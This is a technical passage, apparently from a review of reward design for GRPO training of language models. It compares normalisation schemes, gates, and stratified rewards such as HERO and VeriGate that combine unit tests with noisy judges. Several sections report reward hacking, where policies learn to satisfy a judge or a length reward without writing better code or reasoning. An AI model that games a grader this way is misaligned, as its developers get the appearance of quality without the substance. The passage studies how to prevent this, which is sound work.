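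| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it probably dominated the raw sum, which may explain the 0%. With division by the group's standard deviation, a group whose rollouts tied on correctness could still give full-sized advantages for format. The same division amplifies a judge's noise, but here it would have amplified a small but reliable signal.

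Both rewards in this experiment came from fixed rules, so it didn't test how GDPO handles a noisy judge. In principle, separate normalisation rescales the judge's scores to unit variance in every group, mixed or uniform. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which had already proposed a separate advantage for each reward, proves that with K uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the combined advantage correlates at 1/√K with each reward. For a test and a judge at equal weights, the correlation with the judge's scores is 0.71, even if those scores are pure noise.

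*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) argues that ε stabilises a reward that is nearly constant within a group. This is true of a format reward that every response earns, but not of a judge whose scores differ by 0.02, because that difference is thousands of times larger than a typical ε.

Separate normalisation also changes the exchange rate between the graders. Under GRPO, two responses with the same weighted sum always get the same advantage, but *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that this no longer holds when each reward has its own normalisation. A pass is now worth

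w/(1 − w) × (standard deviation of j)/(standard deviation of t)

judge points, so it is worth less when the judge's scores are close together. A w above 0.5 no longer guarantees that passing responses outrank failing ones.

Among the first four median functions, C fails its tests but has the highest judge score. At w = 0.5, C's reward under the plain sum is below the group mean, so GRPO pushes the policy away from it. GDPO gives C an advantage of +0.15 before the batch step, almost as much as the +0.19 it gives A, a working function. Under GDPO, C's advantage stays positive until w reaches about 0.58, compared with 0.44 under GRPO.

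GDPO does have one important advantage when w is large. It applies the weights after the group step, so the factor 1 − w survives in uniform groups, as long as the batch also contains mixed ones. The next table gives the judge's share of the squared advantages at w = 0.9, with σ = 0.1, eight rollouts per group and the same pass rate on every prompt:

| Pass rate | GRPO | GDPO | No division, or division by the batch's standard deviation |
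|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 3.5% | 0.26% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 14% | 1.2% |

At equal weights, this benefit disappears. With a pass rate of 0.95, the judge's share is about 75% under GDPO and 69% under GRPO.

Wang included a GDPO-style variant in his experiments. It didn't collapse, but its success rate was 31.2%, well below the 49.5% baseline.

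### Changing the divisor

The simplest remedy is to drop the division by the standard deviation. The advantages of the four passing functions then shrink from ±1.41 to ±0.002, and w again has the effect the developer intended. The results of Li and colleagues and of Wang support this remedy. However, the 0% format score illustrates the risk when one reward has a much smaller scale than another. Shen and colleagues also note that removing the division reduces one kind of bias but makes the gradient noisier.

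Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the size of the update stable without enlarging the advantages in each uniform group. According to *Many Right Answers*, a group then contributes in proportion to its share of the batch's reward variance. In a batch with a pass rate of 0.95, the four functions would get advantages of about ±0.01. But if every group in the batch is uniform, the batch's standard deviation also comes from the judge alone, and the judge's weight cancels again.

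Dropping the division doesn't give complete protection in that case either. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so if all the advantages stay tiny for long enough, the update steps can return to ordinary size.

A developer who wants to keep GRPO's formula could raise ε instead. With ε = 0.1, advantages in a uniform group with a reward spread of 0.01 shrink to about 9% of their usual size, while those in a half-passing group with a spread of 0.45 shrink only to about 82%. The right value depends on w and the judge's scale.

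### Ignoring differences within the noise

Another option is to use the judge only when its scores within a group differ by more than its noise can explain. The developer has the judge grade each response in a sample several times and measures τ, the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same response. If the noise is Gaussian, the scores of eight equally good responses will have a sample standard deviation above 1.42τ only 5% of the time. When a group's standard deviation is below that threshold, the developer replaces all its judge scores with their mean, so the judge has no effect on that group.

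The threshold discards some real information. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, more than half of such groups will fall below it. Averaging four independent gradings of each response halves τ, which lets smaller differences through but requires four times as much judging. Neither the threshold nor averaging detects a shared bias.

Rounding the scores is not enough. Scores of 0.749 and 0.751 round to 0.7 and 0.8, and GRPO's normalisation then scales that 0.1 gap up to a full-sized difference.

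### Skipping or anchoring uniform groups

Some training methods, such as AGPO, described by Shen and colleagues, already exclude from the loss any group whose responses are all right or all wrong. With a judge in the reward, the filter has to use the test results, because the judge's scores rarely leave the total rewards in such a group identical.

Skipping these groups removes the amplified noise, but also the groups where a judge can add the most. At a pass rate of 0.95, it discards about two-thirds of the data. Wang tried dropping only the groups in which every attempt failed. This prevented the collapse, but the success rate was 39.6%, about 10 points below the baseline. It also discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. A gate also removes the noise from all-fail groups, since every response gets 0, but not from groups in which every response passes. The narrow score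 bands that Tao and colleagues use don't prevent this amplification either if GRPO divides by the spread within the band.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) keeps groups in which every response is correct and appends artificial zero-reward samples to them. Adding one zero reward to our four passing functions raises the sample standard deviation to 0.43. The four functions then get advantages between +0.44 and +0.45, so the judge's preferences barely matter and the update reinforces all four almost equally. Adding more zeros increases these advantages, but the paper reports that larger advantages didn't improve performance.

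### Getting a better ranking from the judge

These remedies limit the effect of a poor ranking, but a developer can also try to improve the ranking itself. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of difficult translations between Chinese and English, each pairing an expert's translation with a weaker model's. When DeepSeek-R1 scored each translation separately, it ranked 47.2% of the pairs correctly, barely above the 44.7% for random scores. When it was given the candidates together, it ranked 81.8% correctly.

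These figures count ties as errors, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer the wrong translation in the other 52.8% of pairs. In training, a uniform group whose scores all tie produces no update, whereas a small difference in the wrong direction produces a full-sized update towards the worse response.

Yang and colleagues warn that a judge scoring a group of translations together may give a high score to the best of several bad ones, because its scores only compare the candidates with each other. It may also spread its scores widely when the candidates are nearly the same. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then no longer keep small differences small, because the judge would already have enlarged them.

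## Paying for judged quality only when the test passes

A different normalisation limits how strongly judge scores affect the update, but a response that fails the test can still earn judge points unless a gate prevents it. Gates differ mainly in how much reward they give a passing response with a low judge score.

### Forms of gate

The simplest gate multiplies the two grades:

r = t·j

A failing response gets 0 and a passing one gets its judge score. Another version pays a full point for the pass and treats the judge's score as a bonus:

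r = t·(1 + λj)

Here λ is the largest possible bonus. The earlier gate, which pays w·t + (1 − w)·j to passing responses, is the same rule on a different scale, with λ = (1 − w)/w. The change of scale doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. As λ grows, the bonus rule approaches the product.

The conditioned reward of Liu and colleagues is more general. It always includes one reward, r_l, and adds another, r_k, only if r_l reaches a threshold. If r_l is a pass-or-fail test and r_k is the judge's score, this is the bonus rule with λ = 1. The threshold matters more when the test gives partial credit. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of test cases passed and added a length reward only if the code passed every case.

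In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) use an accuracy threshold to decide which scores count. A response below the threshold earns its accuracy score alone. A response at or above it earns a weighted average of accuracy, a score for pointing to the right objects in an image, and a score for reasoning. With their weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 1, a correct answer that gets zero on the other two scores still earns about 0.48. This formula could penalise improvement if accuracy were graded and the threshold lower. With a threshold of 0.8, an answer with an accuracy of 0.79 would earn 0.79, but one with an accuracy of 0.80 and zero on the other two scores would earn only 0.38.

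A soft gate lowers the reward for failing one requirement without setting it to zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one for combining several reward models:

u = Σ log σ(r_i − r_i^ref)

Here r_i is the response's score for property i, and r_i^ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. The sigmoid σ turns the difference into an estimated probability that the response beats the reference. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, so u is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect, but only if the judgements of the different properties are independent for a given prompt and response.

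Wang and colleagues compare two responses on two properties. The first has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each property, and the second has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw reward-model scores add up to the same total. But the first has a 0.81 chance of beating the reference on both properties, compared with 0.45 for the second, so its log-sigmoid sum is higher.

Their experiments combined helpfulness and harmlessness, neither of which has a unit test. To apply the formula to the four median functions, we have to turn the test result into a probability. Suppose that code has a 95% chance of working if it passes and a 5% chance if it fails, and treat j as the probability that it is readable. The rewards are then:

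| Response | Test t | Judge j | Product | Bonus, λ = 0.5 | Conditioned reward | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 | −0.97 |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.70 | −0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.05 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.61 |

All four rules rank B first and A second. The log-sigmoid sum also ranks C above D, as a stratified reward would, but it doesn't guarantee that failing responses rank below passing ones. C would outrank a passing function with a judge score below 0.05.

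### Correct responses with low judge scores

Suppose we replace A with E, a working function with a judge score of 0.02, perhaps because all its variable names are single letters. The product gives E a reward of 0.02, hardly more than broken code gets. E's advantage in the group is −0.46, compared with −0.52 for C and D, so the update pushes the policy away from E almost as hard as from the functions that fail. The bonus rule with λ = 0.5 gives E a reward of 1.01 and an advantage of +0.60.

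This weakness has no effect under GRPO when E is the only function that passes, because normalisation gives E an advantage of +1.5 whether its judge score is 0.02 or 1. The product therefore harms a correct response mainly when another correct response in the group has a much higher judge score. However, if E is the only function that passes and its judge score is exactly 0, every reward in the group is 0 and the policy learns nothing from its one success.

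The log-sigmoid sum can penalise a low judge score even more heavily, because the logarithm has no lower limit. With the probabilities above, a working function with a judge score of 0.01 would get −4.66, slightly less than D.

The bonus rule always gives a passing response a higher reward than a failing one, but not always a positive advantage. If seven of eight rollouts pass, six with a judge score of 0.8 and one with 0.2, the passing response with the lower score gets an advantage of −0.47 at λ = 1 and +0.10 at λ = 0.2. Keeping λ below 1/6 guarantees a positive advantage for every passing response in a group of eight with at least one failure. If all eight pass, λ cancels, as w did under the weighted sum, and any response with a below-average judge score gets a negative advantage.

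### How many passes the policy can trade away

A gate restricts the trade of passes for judge points without ruling it out. The average reward under the bonus rule is

p·(1 + λ·m)

where p is the pass rate and m is the mean judge score of the passing responses. A habit that raises m by Δj increases the reward as long as the share of passes it loses is below

λΔj / (1 + λ(m + Δj))

With λ = 0.5, m = 0.5 and Δj = 0.3, that share is 10.7%. The gain in judge score can therefore offset a drop in the pass rate of about 6 percentage points if the policy starts at 60%, but only about 1 point if it starts at 10%.

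In the equivalent weighted sum, a pass is also worth two judge points, so w is about 0.67. If the habit raises every response's judge score by 0.3, it can offset a drop of 15 percentage points in the pass rate, whatever the starting rate. On a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time, the habit would therefore raise the expected reward even if it eliminated every pass. The gate prevents this because only passing responses receive judge points.

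The product is a much weaker safeguard because it gives no separate reward for passing the test. The same habit still increases the average reward until it eliminates 37.5% of the passes.

### Groups in which nothing passes

The main cost of a hard gate is that it teaches the policy nothing when every rollout fails. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G is (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 0.05 and a group size of 8, about 66% of groups contain no pass. The chance depends heavily on both numbers:

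| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Sampling more responses helps a lot at a pass rate of 0.05, but it takes more compute. It helps less when the average pass rate is low because the policy often solves some prompts and never solves others. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often every sampled response to a prompt fails for Qwen2.5 models. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass through the data, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were similar.

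A test-only reward has the same gap, so adding a gated judge doesn't make it worse. But unlike a weighted sum, the gated reward provides no update from the judge on these prompts. That may not matter if the judge grades readability, since its update would only train the policy to write tidier broken code. The loss matters more if the judge's scores reflect which attempts came closest to working.

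Rewarding the share of test cases passed is a natural way to fill the gap without a judge. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that this reward gives more varied feedback. Among the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values. But the trained policies did no better than those trained on an all-or-nothing test, so a denser reward isn't necessarily more useful.

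### An easy reward that crowds out a hard one

Even without judge noise, there is a reason to use a gate when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues studied this case by training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on maths problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A program can check the length exactly, so the experiment isolates the effect of this difference in difficulty but doesn't test a noisy judge.

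A policy can earn the length reward simply by stopping early. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness temporarily fell. For the 7B model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed behaviour. On AIME, a competition-maths benchmark, the share of over-length answers moved by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a length weight of 0.25.

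The exchange rate may explain why. Before training, 85.6% of the model's AIME answers were over the limit and 55.4% were correct. After GRPO training at equal weights, 2.1% were over the limit and 50.2% were correct. The policy had therefore gained 0.835 in length reward and lost 0.052 in correctness. That trade raises the total for any length weight above about 0.06, well below the smallest weight Liu and colleagues tried. (This is only a rough estimate, because AIME isn't the training set.)

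Paying for length only on correct answers had a much larger effect. The table gives accuracy, with the share of over-length answers in brackets:

| Benchmark | GRPO, plain sum | GRPO, gated length | GDPO, plain sum | GDPO, gated length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| MATH | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
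| Minerva | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

Under the plain sum with equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long right one both earn 1 point. With the gate, the wrong answer earns nothing, so the policy has less reason to cut its reasoning short on a hard problem. The extra length is concentrated on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, as we would expect if the policy uses the extra tokens to solve difficult problems.

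However, the gate didn't raise accuracy on every benchmark. Under GRPO, accuracy rose on AIME but fell by about 1 point on three other benchmarks, and the average over all five stayed at 68.3%. Under GDPO, the average rose from 68.9% to 70.3%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its large gains are somewhat uncertain even with 16 sampled answers per problem.

Separate normalisation may be one reason GDPO benefits more from the gate. In our median example at equal weights, GDPO gave the broken function C an advantage of +0.15 before the batch step. If we set the judge scores of failing functions to 0 before normalising, C's advantage falls to −0.84, because both rewards then push the policy away from it.

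The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable. Lowering the weight on the gated reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers on AIME and MATH.

### Judged reasoning on passing code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested a gate that combines unit tests with a learned judge. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO. Each response contains written reasoning followed by code. The response earns 1 point for the correct format and 1 point if the code passes every test. If the code passes, the response also earns the judge's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. Apart from the format point, this is the bonus rule with λ = 1.

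To train the judge, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write a reasoning process for each problem, then produce improved versions of it and degraded versions with subtle factual errors or gaps in logic. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, learned to prefer the better version in each pair. On 219 manually checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it chose the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%, so the distinction is hard even for a much stronger model.

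They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on coding problems. Its average score across several benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with only the format and test rewards, and 58.5% with the gated judge added. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the model trained with the judge also used 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without it, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain there.

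Some of these differences are based on few problems. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, of which the test-only model solved 39 and the gated model 46. But the gated model matched or beat the test-only model on every benchmark. In Fan and colleagues' maths experiments, the same judge also raised the average on three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%.

A comparison of three reward rules tests the gate more directly. One rule added the judge's score whether or not the code passed. Another multiplied the judge's score by the share of test cases passed, so nearly correct code still received most of that score. The third was the hard gate. Over the first 500 steps, the hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench and always adding the judge's score did worst.

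When the rewards were added directly, the judge's score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Direct addition weights the rewards equally, which corresponds to w = 0.5 and rules out inversions among responses with the same format score. The policy still learned to satisfy the judge without writing better code, as the earlier arithmetic suggested it could.

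With the hard gate, the judge's score rose slowly and stayed moderate. Part of that difference may arise because the plotted average includes the zeros that failing code receives, in which case it can't exceed the pass rate. Fan and colleagues also didn't test direct addition with a smaller weight on the judge, so the comparison doesn't show that every weighted sum would fail.

The partial gate's weaker result is perhaps more surprising, since code that passes most of its tests often comes from mostly sound reasoning. Fan and colleagues suggest that judge scores for incorrect programs are noisy and easy to exploit. But they also found that some programs with good reasoning behind them failed because of something as minor as a missing import, and a hard gate gives no reward for that reasoning.

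A second deterministic check can recover some information from failing code. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues used a reward of 1 for passing all the tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for code that didn't compile. After 400 steps, the model scored 24.1% on LiveCodeBench with this reward, 25.3% with the gated reward and 27.1% with the two added together. The compiler and test runner can distinguish kinds of failure without giving the policy a judge to exploit, though these gains again amount to only a few problems.

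### A judge for all-fail groups

In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues also use a gate, but they consult the judge only when every response in the group fails the test. If some pass and some fail, the test alone determines the update. If all pass, the reward produces no update.

Their judge is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. For each step, the method adds the scores of that step and all later steps, then compares the total with the average over all steps in the group. A step therefore gets more credit when the steps after it also score well.

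The results show how much damage the judge can do outside all-fail groups. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500, a harder one:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Judge only, one score per response | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Same judge score, all-fail groups only | 71.0% | 39.6% |
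| Judge only, step by step | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Using one judge score per response for every group severely reduced accuracy, but using it only for groups in which every response failed the answer check brought accuracy back to the level reached with the check alone. VeriGate did slightly better than the check alone on these benchmarks. Its largest gain was on AMC, another set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate gained 0 to 4 points over the check alone.

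The rows without the gate drop the answer check, so they don't test a weighted sum. Agrawal and colleagues came closer to testing one in a separate experiment, where they added λ times the test result to the judge's score at every step, for every prompt, with λ between 0 and 1. Raising λ gave no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly on GSM8K and AMC.

When every response fails, the added term is zero, so this mixture gives the same update as VeriGate. Any disadvantage must therefore come from groups with at least one pass, where the mixture lets the judge influence the update and VeriGate doesn't. But the mixture adds the test result at every step rather than once per response. If the method then sums over later steps, a correct solution with ten steps gets 10λ at its first step and only λ at its last, which could distort training in a way that an ordinary weighted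 sum would not.

It is also unclear how much the judge helps on the problems it was added for. On a set of hard prompts, Agrawal and colleagues compared VeriGate with training on one judge score per response. The policy trained on that score averaged 0.51 from the judge it trained with but only 0.03 from a second judge, a clear sign of reward hacking. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement carried over better to the second judge. The reasoning may have improved, but both policies answered under 2% of the problems correctly.

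VeriGate also relies on the judge where the judge's scores are least trustworthy. Agrawal and colleagues found that these scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

VeriGate uses the judge only on failures and ReCode uses it only on passes, but I think they agree on the more important point, which is that a failing response's judge score shouldn't bring its reward closer to a passing response's. Neither design allows this. The choice between them depends on what the judge measures. A judge of partial progress is most useful when nothing passes, while a judge of readability or reasoning quality is more useful for choosing among responses that pass.

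### A product compared with a sum

*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared a product directly with a sum, with less clear results. The policy answers questions from retrieved documents, and a check tests whether its response contains the reference answer. The graded reward comes from the policy's own probabilities instead of a judge. It measures how much less likely the response becomes under the policy when a key supporting document is removed from the full set. A large drop suggests that the response relies on the evidence.

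On its own, this evidence reward can favour a wrong answer that follows a misleading document. Multiplying it by the check removes that possibility. Tan and colleagues tried the product and the sum with two versions of the evidence reward, which differ in how they treat multiple supporting documents. They tested the policies on RAGQA, a collection of question-answering benchmarks, and PRGB, which measures faithfulness to the documents:

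| Evidence reward | Combination | RAGQA | PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important document | Sum | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Most important document | Product | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| Average over documents | Sum | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| Average over documents | Product | 83.1% | 78.2% |

The product scored highest on RAGQA and the sum won the other three comparisons, but all the differences were 1.3 points or less. Tan and colleagues conclude that the product works best, though these results give little reason to prefer either rule.

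The way they rescale the evidence reward may have hurt the product's results. Before multiplying, they subtract the lowest score in each group and divide by the range, so the lowest-scoring response always gets 0. If that response is correct, the product gives it no more reward than a wrong answer. If it's the only correct response, the whole group gets 0. The bonus rule would avoid this by still giving 1 point for correctness.

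The choice of training prompts, by contrast, probably reduced the usual drawback of a gate, which is that groups with no correct answer produce no update. Tan and colleagues drew 90% of the prompts from questions that the model had answered correctly in 10% to 87.5% of eight attempts, and the rest from questions it had always answered correctly. Few groups would therefore have lacked a correct answer, at least early in training. On prompts the policy rarely solves, a product would leave many more groups without an update.

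## Lexicographic rules and stratified rewards

A gate ignores the judge's scores for failing responses, whereas a lexicographic rule uses them to rank failing responses against each other, all below every passing response. GRPO needs rewards rather than a ranking, so the rule is usually implemented as a *stratified reward*, which confines failing responses to one band of rewards and passing responses to a higher one.

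### Writing the ranking as one number

With a pass-or-fail test and a judge score between 0 and 1, this takes very little arithmetic:

r = c·t + j, with c greater than 1

Failing responses receive a reward between 0 and 1, passing ones receive between c and c + 1, and the judge's score determines the order within each range. At c = 1 the ranges meet, so a failing response with a perfect judge score ties with a passing one that the judge scores 0.

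This stratified reward is the weighted sum on a different scale, with c in place of k. Any weighted sum with a bounded judge and w above 0.5 therefore already ranks responses lexicographically. Stratifying mainly adds a way to bound the judge's scores and a choice of band width.

If the judge is a reward model with unbounded scores, a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid can map them to a fixed range without changing their order. The method also works when the test has more than two possible results. For a suite of 50 cases, r = 2n + j has 51 bands and ranks responses first by n, the number of cases passed, and then by the judge's score j.

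The method fails when the first quantity is continuous. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on two continuous quantities. To see why, suppose one judge scores correctness as x and another scores readability as y, both anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a function u gives a higher number to whichever pair (x, y) ranks higher.

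For each x, u(x, 1) must be larger than u(x, 0), which leaves an interval between them. The intervals for different values of x can't overlap, because every pair with a larger x ranks above every pair with a smaller one. Each interval contains a rational number, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as values of x. But the rational numbers can be put in a list, and no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1, so u can't exist.

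A computer stores only finitely many values, so a developer could in principle build a reward band for each. In practice, two continuous scores hardly ever tie, so readability would almost never count, and a difference of 0.0001 in the correctness score, which may be noise, would decide the ranking. Rounding the correctness score to coarse steps creates ties again, but it also puts some nearly equal scores in different bands.

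### Qwen2.5-Math's reward

The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), on a family of maths models from Alibaba, contains an early stratified reward:

r = σ(0.5·r_m) + (t − 1)

Here r_m is the raw score from a reward model, t is the result of an answer check and σ is the sigmoid function. Correct responses therefore earn between 0 and 1 and incorrect ones between −1 and 0.

The constant −1 drops out of the advantages, which leaves t + σ(0.5·r_m), an equal-weight sum of the test and a squashed judge score. The bands touch at 0 but don't overlap, because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. Every correct response therefore gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, but the gap can be very small. A correct response with a raw score of −10 gets 0.007, and an incorrect one with a raw score of +10 gets −0.007, so the update would treat them almost identically.

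Such strong disagreements should be fairly rare with this judge. The Qwen team trained it on six sampled responses per problem, labelling a response positive if its final answer was right. Unlike a readability judge, it therefore estimates the same thing the check measures.

The choice of training problems also limits the judge's influence. The team kept only problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and GRPO sampled 32 responses to each. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, the chance that all 32 responses fail is about 1 in 10,000. Uniform groups, in which the judge alone would determine the update, should therefore be rare at the start of training.

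### HERO's two bands

The stratified reward with the most detailed evidence is HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which Tao and colleagues at Meta published in October 2025. HERO splits each group by test result and rescales the judge's scores separately in each part:

s = (r_m − min) / (max − min + ε)

The minimum and maximum cover only the responses with the same test result. The reward is then

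- −α + 2α·s for a failing response
- 1 − β + 2β·s for a passing response

Failing responses therefore score between −α and α, and passing ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. The bands can't overlap if α + β is below 1. Tao and colleagues allow α and β as large as 1, but set both to 0.05 for training on easy-to-verify problems and 0.1 for the other training sets.

To compare this with Qwen2.5-Math's reward, take the four median functions again and treat their judge scores as already squashed:

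| Response | Test t | Judge j | Qwen2.5-Math reward | Advantage | HERO reward, α = β = 0.05 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.52 | 0.95 | +0.78 |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.98 | 1.05 | +0.95 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.78 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −1.32 | −0.05 | −0.95 |

Both rewards produce the same ranking, but Qwen2.5-Math's reward barely discourages C, the broken function that the judge likes, while HERO's discourages it nearly as much as D.

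Rescaling within each part makes the reward model's arbitrary zero and unit irrelevant, but it also discards the size of the differences between scores. The lowest-scoring passing response gets the bottom of its band and the highest gets the top, whether their raw scores are 20 points apart or 0.02. If only one response passes, its score is both the minimum and the maximum, so the response gets the bottom of the band however high that score is.

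Rewards can rank every pass above every fail and still give some advantages the wrong sign. Suppose that eight rollouts include one pass, one fail with a high judge score, and six fails with equal, lower scores. With α = β = 0.1, the rewards are 0.9 for the pass, 0.1 for the high-scoring fail, and −0.1 for each of the other six. The mean is 0.05, so the high-scoring fail has a positive advantage and the update reinforces it. In a group of eight, equal half-widths below 1/14 (about 0.071) put every pass above the average and every fail below it. The 0.05 setting satisfies this condition.

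HERO also multiplies each group's rewards by a weight that grows with the spread of the judge's raw scores, so that prompts whose responses receive very different scores count for more. The paper's appendix gives a range of 0.4 to 3 for this weight.

As written, this step should have no effect under standard GRPO, because every reward in a group gets the same multiplier and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Tao and colleagues don't specify whether their version divides by the standard deviation. They call the step "advantage reweighting", so perhaps their code applies the weight after normalisation.

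### What HERO gained

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base. Tao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it by GRPO on 2,000 maths problems with eight rollouts per prompt. The judge was AceMath-RM-7B, a reward model for maths, and the check was a program that compares final answers.

They repeated this with easy-to-verify problems, hard-to-verify problems (those whose sampled solutions had failed the answer checker) and half of each. The easy tests are four benchmarks whose answers a program can check. On HardVerify-Math and TextBookReasoning, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

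| Training problems | Reward | Easy tests, average | HardVerify-Math | TextBookReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Judge only | 56.4% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| Easy to verify | Check only | 58.3% | 61.0% | 53.1% |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% | 59.3% |
| Hard to verify | Judge only | 55.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |
| Hard to verify | Check only | 47.4% | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
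| Half of each | Judge only | 55.1% | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| Half of each | Check only | 56.1% | 62.4% | 55.3% |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8% | 71.4% | 56.7% |

(The judge-only scores on all four easy benchmarks are identical for the hard-to-verify and half-and-half sets, which looks like a copying error.)

HERO's largest gain, 12.2 points over the check alone, was on HardVerify-Math after training on easy-to-verify problems. That benchmark has 250 problems, and the policy answered each one once, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain is too large to be only sampling error in the test, but it didn't carry over to the paper's other model.

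With the weaker model OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base and the same kind of training problems, HERO scored 28.4% on HardVerify-Math, against 31.6% for the check alone. HERO still scored higher on TextBookReasoning (36.7% against about 29%) and on the easy tests (40.1% against 37.6%). The evidence is therefore stronger for a modest general improvement than for a 12-point one.

A larger judge didn't add much. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter version raised Qwen's average on the easy tests from 62.0% to 62.8% but lowered its HardVerify-Math score from 73.2% to 71.4%.

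### HERO compared with a weighted sum

Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a plain weighted sum at three weights. With w as the weight on the check, the results on the same two measures were:

| Reward | Easy tests, average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Sum, w = 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, w = 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, w = 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
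| HERO without prompt reweighting | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best sum beat the check alone by only 0.4 points on each measure. In a separate comparison, a reward without judge scores in either band reached 59.4% and 62.2%, slightly higher than any of the sums. So adding the judge at a fixed weight had no clear benefit here.

HERO beats the best weighted sum by 3.3 points on the easy tests and 11.8 on HardVerify-Math. Part of this lead may come from prompt reweighting, which the sums apparently didn't have. Without reweighting, the lead shrinks to 2.1 and 8.0 points. The 8.0-point lead is about twice the standard error of a difference between two runs on 250 problems, and that standard error doesn't include variation in training.

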